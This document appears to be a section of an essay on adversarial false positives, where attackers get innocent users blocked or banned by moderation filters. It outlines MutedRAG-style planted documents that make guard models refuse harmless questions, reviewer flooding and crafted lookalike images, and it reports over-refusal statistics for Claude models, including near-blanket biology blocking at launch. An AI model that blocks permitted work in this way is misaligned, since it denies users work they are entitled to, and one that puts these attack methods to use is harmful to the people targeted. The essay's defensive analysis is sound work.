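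Levy and Robinson sort online child abuse into seven "harm archetypes", such as grooming, offenders swapping pictures, and people sharing an illegal picture in disgust or as a joke. The list covers only harms that moderation should prevent, not harms that it causes. They use it to work out when an attacker would gain from a false positive. Someone grooming a child may send real abuse pictures to win the child's trust and has no use for a harmless picture that a filter wrongly flags, but such a picture would be useful to someone who wants another person investigated.

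Levy and Robinson think existing procedures deal with this second attacker, because material goes through several independent checks before it reaches the police. In 2021, for example, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 of them to local forces. Some of the others were incomplete or turned out not to involve child abuse, but the paper doesn't give a number.

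These checks protect people from a police investigation, but not from losing their accounts. The Discord users targeted in 2023 lost theirs without anyone needing to contact the police, and the two fathers whom Google reported never got theirs back, even after investigators cleared them. A year before the Discord attack, Levy and Robinson wrote that they knew of no real attack on a perceptual hash in over a decade of use. The Discord attack didn't need to break the hash. A threat model for moderation should therefore count a lost account as a harm in itself and include attackers who only exploit mistakes on the list.

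General catalogues of attacks on AI are organised more by how an attack works than by whom it hurts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to an OECD summary, it classes attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. A presentation by Vassilev defines an availability violation as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. An induced false positive is both, since the guard model gives a wrong verdict and the user loses access to the service. But a team that treats it as an integrity problem may count only wrong verdicts, and one that treats it as an availability problem may measure only downtime, so either team could miss that one person lost an account.

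The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks for software built on language models. None of the titles in the 2026 list, as given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, mentions wrongful blocking. Several cover ways to cause it, including prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in the embeddings that RAG systems use to search. Another, "unbounded consumption", probably covers text that traps a guard model in long reasoning. The 2025 version included queries that run up computing costs or crash a system, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP recommends guardrails as a defence, so a team could work through the whole list without asking whether an attacker could turn the team's guardrail against its users.

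### Four questions to ask about a system

The attacks described so far suggest four questions that these catalogues leave out.

| System | Who can write the input? | Who bears the decision? | What happens without a verdict? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image check on uploads | Anyone who can get the user to post a picture | The uploader | The upload waits or goes through | The platform's reviewers |
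| Guard model for a chatbot | The user, and whoever supplied the template or picture | The user | The request is blocked or answered, depending on the setting | The operator, after finding the added material |
| Assistant that searches documents | Anyone who can post a document | The person asking | No answer | The operator, by removing the document |
| Malware scanner | The malware's author | Everyone who relies on the scan | The file is released or held | Nobody, once the malware has stolen data |
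| Abuse reports | Anyone with an account | The person reported | The post usually stays up | The platform, on appeal |
| Police referral of threats | Anyone who can sign in to the account, or open one in someone's name | The person named on the account | Staff decide | The company and the police, but only partly |

In every row, someone other than the person affected by the decision can write the input, so a verdict on the content is not enough to blame the person affected. The last column shows how careful the operator has to be before acting, since a police search is harder to undo than hiding a post.

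### Measuring adversarial false positives

An operator can test how easily an attacker could turn its filter against users. It needs *N* requests that people have judged safe. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the filter blocks request *x* and 0 if it allows it, and let *a*(*x*) be the same request after the attacker has added text, altered a picture or planted a document. Then

ordinary false positive rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*),

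adversarial false positive rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*a*(*x*)).

"Safe" here describes the user's request. In the MutedRAG attack, for example, the planted document makes the whole prompt harmful, but the traveller's question about damp rooms is still harmless, so a refusal should count as a false positive in the test.

The operator should report both rates together with the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. The three filters below are invented.

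| Filter | Safe requests blocked, no attack | Safe requests blocked under attack | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 3% | 15% | 88% |
| C, switched off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Filter C has the best false positive rates because it does nothing, so these rates have to be reported with the detection rate. The choice between A and B depends on how common attacks are. If a share *q* of safe requests is under attack, A wrongly blocks 0.02 + 0.58*q* of them and B blocks 0.03 + 0.12*q*. B blocks fewer when *q* is above about 0.022 (roughly one request in 46). Below that, A does better on average, but the average is a poor guide if each block can lead to a ban, because the attacker picks who gets banned. B's slightly lower detection rate is the kind of trade-off that Vassilev says organisations have to accept, since they can't maximise both accuracy and resistance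 to attack.

A result means little unless the operator states what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, and whether the figure is for their best attempt or an average one. As with tests for poisoning, the operator should give separate rates for different subjects, languages and groups of users. If an attack fails on all of 300 safe requests, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that it would succeed on less than about 1 per cent of similar requests, and that limit does not apply to a better attack.

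Developers more often use over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model overreacts to a user's own wording. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones. In most of the attacks described here, the user's wording is plain and the problem comes from something another person added. The benchmark prompts are also fixed, so developers can train a model to handle them, while an attacker can keep trying new inputs until one works. Llama Guard 3 had about half its predecessor's false positive rate on ordinary inputs but was easier to attack.

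Benchmark scores can also hide why a filter flags something. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to apply one rule at a time. One rule prohibited offensive wording, with exceptions for mild, joking or quoted words. On a collection of online comments, the models caught 83 to 94 per cent of violations of this rule, but only 57 to 63 per cent of their verdicts were right, so they must have flagged many acceptable comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 25 per cent of the comments that broke a different rule, about harmful intent. The answers treated as correct came from another model's scores and a set of fixed formulas, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if models do react more to wording than to intent, attackers benefit, because they can often supply the wording.

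### Accidental blocking by Claude Fable 5

Testing a moderation system under attack requires a baseline from ordinary use. A recent example comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

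This figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, because it also includes correct blocks. It is hard to compare with rates for single requests. Suppose each session has 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier. If 5 per cent of sessions triggered it, only about 0.26 per cent of requests would.

The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone seeking help with lab results or a biology course must have triggered the classifiers far more often than someone writing a novel. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. Some of the remaining fallbacks are intentional, since Fable 5 still doesn't answer requests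 about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

Other people's actions can also increase accidental blocking. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained before access was restored, that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The researchers were trying to improve safety, but someone who wanted to make a service worse for its other users could try to cause the same effect by publishing jailbreaks that resemble ordinary work.

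Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports how often the models themselves refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and with the extra safeguards turned off.

| Model | Refused through the API, without a system prompt | Refused on claude.ai, with Anthropic's usual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
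| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5 refused about six in 1,000 of these requests and Fable 5.1 about three. The real service also runs classifiers, so users may have more requests blocked than these rates suggest. Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

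The false-positive rate also depends on what a company counts as a mistake. In its system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". But Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of what it considers low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A researcher whose legitimate scan is blocked this way would probably call it a false positive, even if Anthropic doesn't count it as one.

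A fallback to another model does less harm than a refusal, but it still does some. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 per cent on those that its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap, but a model that refused the second set would have passed none of those tasks.

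None of these figures measures what would happen if someone tried to get harmless requests blocked. The attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards in the system card test whether harmful requests get through. In one example, an automated attacker had 400 attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic seems not to have published an adversarial false positive rate. It could measure one by sending the same harmless prompts with the classifiers on, first without an attacker's text and then with it.

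### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can overload the human reviewers who usually correct a filter's mistakes. Levy and Robinson warn that automatic reports could swamp moderators with innocent content, which would also expose the private messages of the people reported.

Suppose a platform's reviewers can clear 1,000 cases a day and receive 200 genuine ones. If an attacker adds 50,000 crafted cases overnight and reviewers take the oldest first, a genuine case that arrives the next morning waits 50 days. The backlog shrinks by 800 cases a day, so it lasts about 62 days. Some 12,500 genuine cases arrive in that time and wait 25 days on average. Clearing the backlog within a week would take more than seven times as many reviewers.

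Reviewers could instead check a random sample of the 50,000. If they open 300, which takes less than a third of a day, and find no violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the batch breaks the rules. That could still be 500 cases, so reviewers would be justified in moving the batch to the back of the queue but not in deleting it. Sampling is also a poor way to find the genuine cases. If 200 of them were mixed in with the crafted ones, a sample of 300 would have about a 30 per cent chance of containing none.

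Grouping duplicates helps if the attacker reused pictures. If all 50,000 cases are copies of 500 pictures, reviewers need to make only 500 decisions, and the longest wait falls to half a day. But an attacker who knows how the software measures similarity could hide an illegal picture among harmless lookalikes, and a reviewer who cleared the group would clear the illegal picture too. Opening three pictures from each group would take a day and a half and catch some of the hidden pictures. An attacker with an image generator could also make every picture different, which would leave no duplicates to group.

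A priority queue puts the most urgent cases first. Suppose the sorting software gives priority to 90 per cent of genuine cases but also to 5 per cent of crafted ones.

| How reviewers work | Longest wait for a genuine case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 50 days | The wait grows with the size of the flood |
| Crafted batch moved to the back after a sample | Less than a third of a day for new cases | Genuine cases inside the batch wait about 62 days |
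| Copies grouped into 500 decisions | Half a day | The attacker can vary every case |
| Priority queue | 2.5 days for nine in ten; 61 days for the rest | The attacker can imitate urgent cases |

The priority queue makes the remaining tenth wait longer, because 180 new priority cases go ahead of them every day. If *W* is their longest wait in days, reviewers have to clear 50,000 + 180*W* cases in that time at 1,000 a day, so *W* is about 61. A platform could prevent this by reserving some reviewers for the ordinary queue, but urgent cases would then take slightly longer.

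The harm also depends on what the platform does while people wait for a review. Hiding one post for 50 days is annoying, but suspending the whole account for that long punishes someone who has not yet been found to have done anything wrong.

### Limiting what one verdict can do

An operator that can't prevent every false positive can still limit the damage from each one. As a first step, the software should record who supplied each part of a prompt, then check the user's request and the outside material both separately and together. If the request is safe by itself but a retrieved document is not, the assistant can leave out the document and answer. It can do the same if the two look safe separately but unsafe together. A user who had split a harmful request between them would then get an answer only to the part in the request, which looks safe by itself. The drawback is that the filter has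 to run three times instead of once.

Blocking an item and punishing its sender should be separate decisions, because they need different amounts of evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the person really broke the rules, *B* the benefit of acting if they did, and *H* the harm of acting if they didn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If *B* is 10 and hiding a post does 2.5 units of harm to an innocent person, the platform should hide it when *p* is above 0.2. If a permanent ban does 90 units of harm and has the same benefit, *p* has to be above 0.9. (A ban probably has a larger benefit too, which would lower the threshold somewhat.)

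But a platform can't simply use its filter's score as *p* and require a higher score before it bans someone. Even if 95 per cent of ordinary uploads that score 0.95 break the rules, an attacker can craft a thousand harmless pictures that all score 0.95, so a stricter threshold would not protect the people who post them.

Severe penalties therefore need evidence that the attacker could not have produced with the same trick. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly confirm 5 per cent of harmless cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly confirm about one case in 8,000. But if the second and third reviewers see the previous verdict and agree with a wrong one 80 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about one in 31. Their mistakes will also coincide if all three look at the same misleading picture. Other files in the account or a record of the person seeking out such material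 would be better evidence, though sign-in records may be needed to rule out a hijacked account.

Levy and Robinson make a similar argument about reports based only on patterns of account activity. Police who are told that an AI model flagged someone as suspicious, but receive no evidence, would almost certainly lack grounds for surveillance or an arrest. Requiring more evidence will sometimes delay action against a real offender, but the platform can reduce this risk by immediately hiding the item and preserving the records, then deciding about the account later.

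Some responses are mild enough to need little evidence. Levy and Robinson suggest a language model on the user's device that would warn the possible victim when it detects signs of grooming and suggest reporting the conversation. A false alarm would then cause an unnecessary warning instead of a ban. They concede that even a mistaken warning could damage the relationship between the two people, and that this needs more research.

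The operator also has to decide what happens when a check gives no verdict. That choice should depend on how much each outcome would harm other people. Suppose a scanner stalls on a software package, and holding the package for an hour would cost the developer $50, while installing malware would cost the company and its customers $500,000. Failing closed, which here means holding the package, is cheaper on average if the chance that the package is malicious is more than about 1 in 10,000. The chance may be lower for ordinary packages, but an attacker can choose which packages make the scanner stall, so a package that stalls it is more suspicious than average.

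A clinic's assistant may need the opposite setting. If a patient describes chest pain and the guard model stalls, silently blocking the conversation could do more harm than an unchecked answer. A fixed message with the emergency number would be safer than either. Many systems could offer a limited service like this when a check fails, as Anthropic does when it passes a request to a weaker model. When a system must fail closed, it should hold only the affected item, so one stalled check doesn't stop everyone else's work.

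### What reversal rates show about appeals

The 2023 reversal rates for child exploitation ranged from 1.1 per cent at Microsoft to 12.8 per cent at Pinterest, with Meta at 3.1 per cent. If every reversal corrects a real mistake,

reversal rate = *e* × *a* × *s*,

where *e* is the share of decisions that were wrong, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. If half of Meta's wronged users appealed and half of those won, the true error rate would be 12.4 per cent. With the same assumptions, Pinterest's error rate would be 51 per cent, which is hard to believe. More probably, Pinterest's users appealed more often or its reviewers were readier to change their minds. A high reversal rate can therefore be a sign of a good appeals process, and a low one a sign that people have given up.

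Data quality is another problem. Grimm found that only about half of the organisations he surveyed published meaningful and reasonably accurate figures on child exploitation. The others published either nothing relevant or severely flawed data.

Discord's newer figure of 10.37 per cent is a share of appeals and covers every kind of violation, so it isn't comparable with the 2023 rates, which are shares of all takedowns or terminations. To make such figures useful, a platform could publish the number of decisions, appeals and reversals for each kind of violation and penalty, along with how long people waited. It could also have reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, which would give a direct estimate of *e* that includes uncontested mistakes.

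Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a service that stores users' content to give a person clear and specific reasons when it removes their post or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its rules. The service must describe the facts it relied on, name the law or rule, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automated tools. With such a notice, a victim of the Discord attack could have identified the picture and explained who had asked them to post it. The same details could help an attacker learn what triggers a penalty, but an attacker with a test account can usually find that out anyway.

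Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and platforms can't leave this to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. A network of false reporters could therefore complain about every rejected report and add to the reviewers' queue each time.

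These rights fit social media better than some of the other systems described here. It is unclear whether a chatbot's refusal to answer counts as a restriction on stored content, so the user may not be entitled to reasons. The rights also do not help job applicants when an employer's poisoned model refuses to summarise their CVs. The employer has to look for such mistakes itself, for example by checking which CVs the system never summarised.
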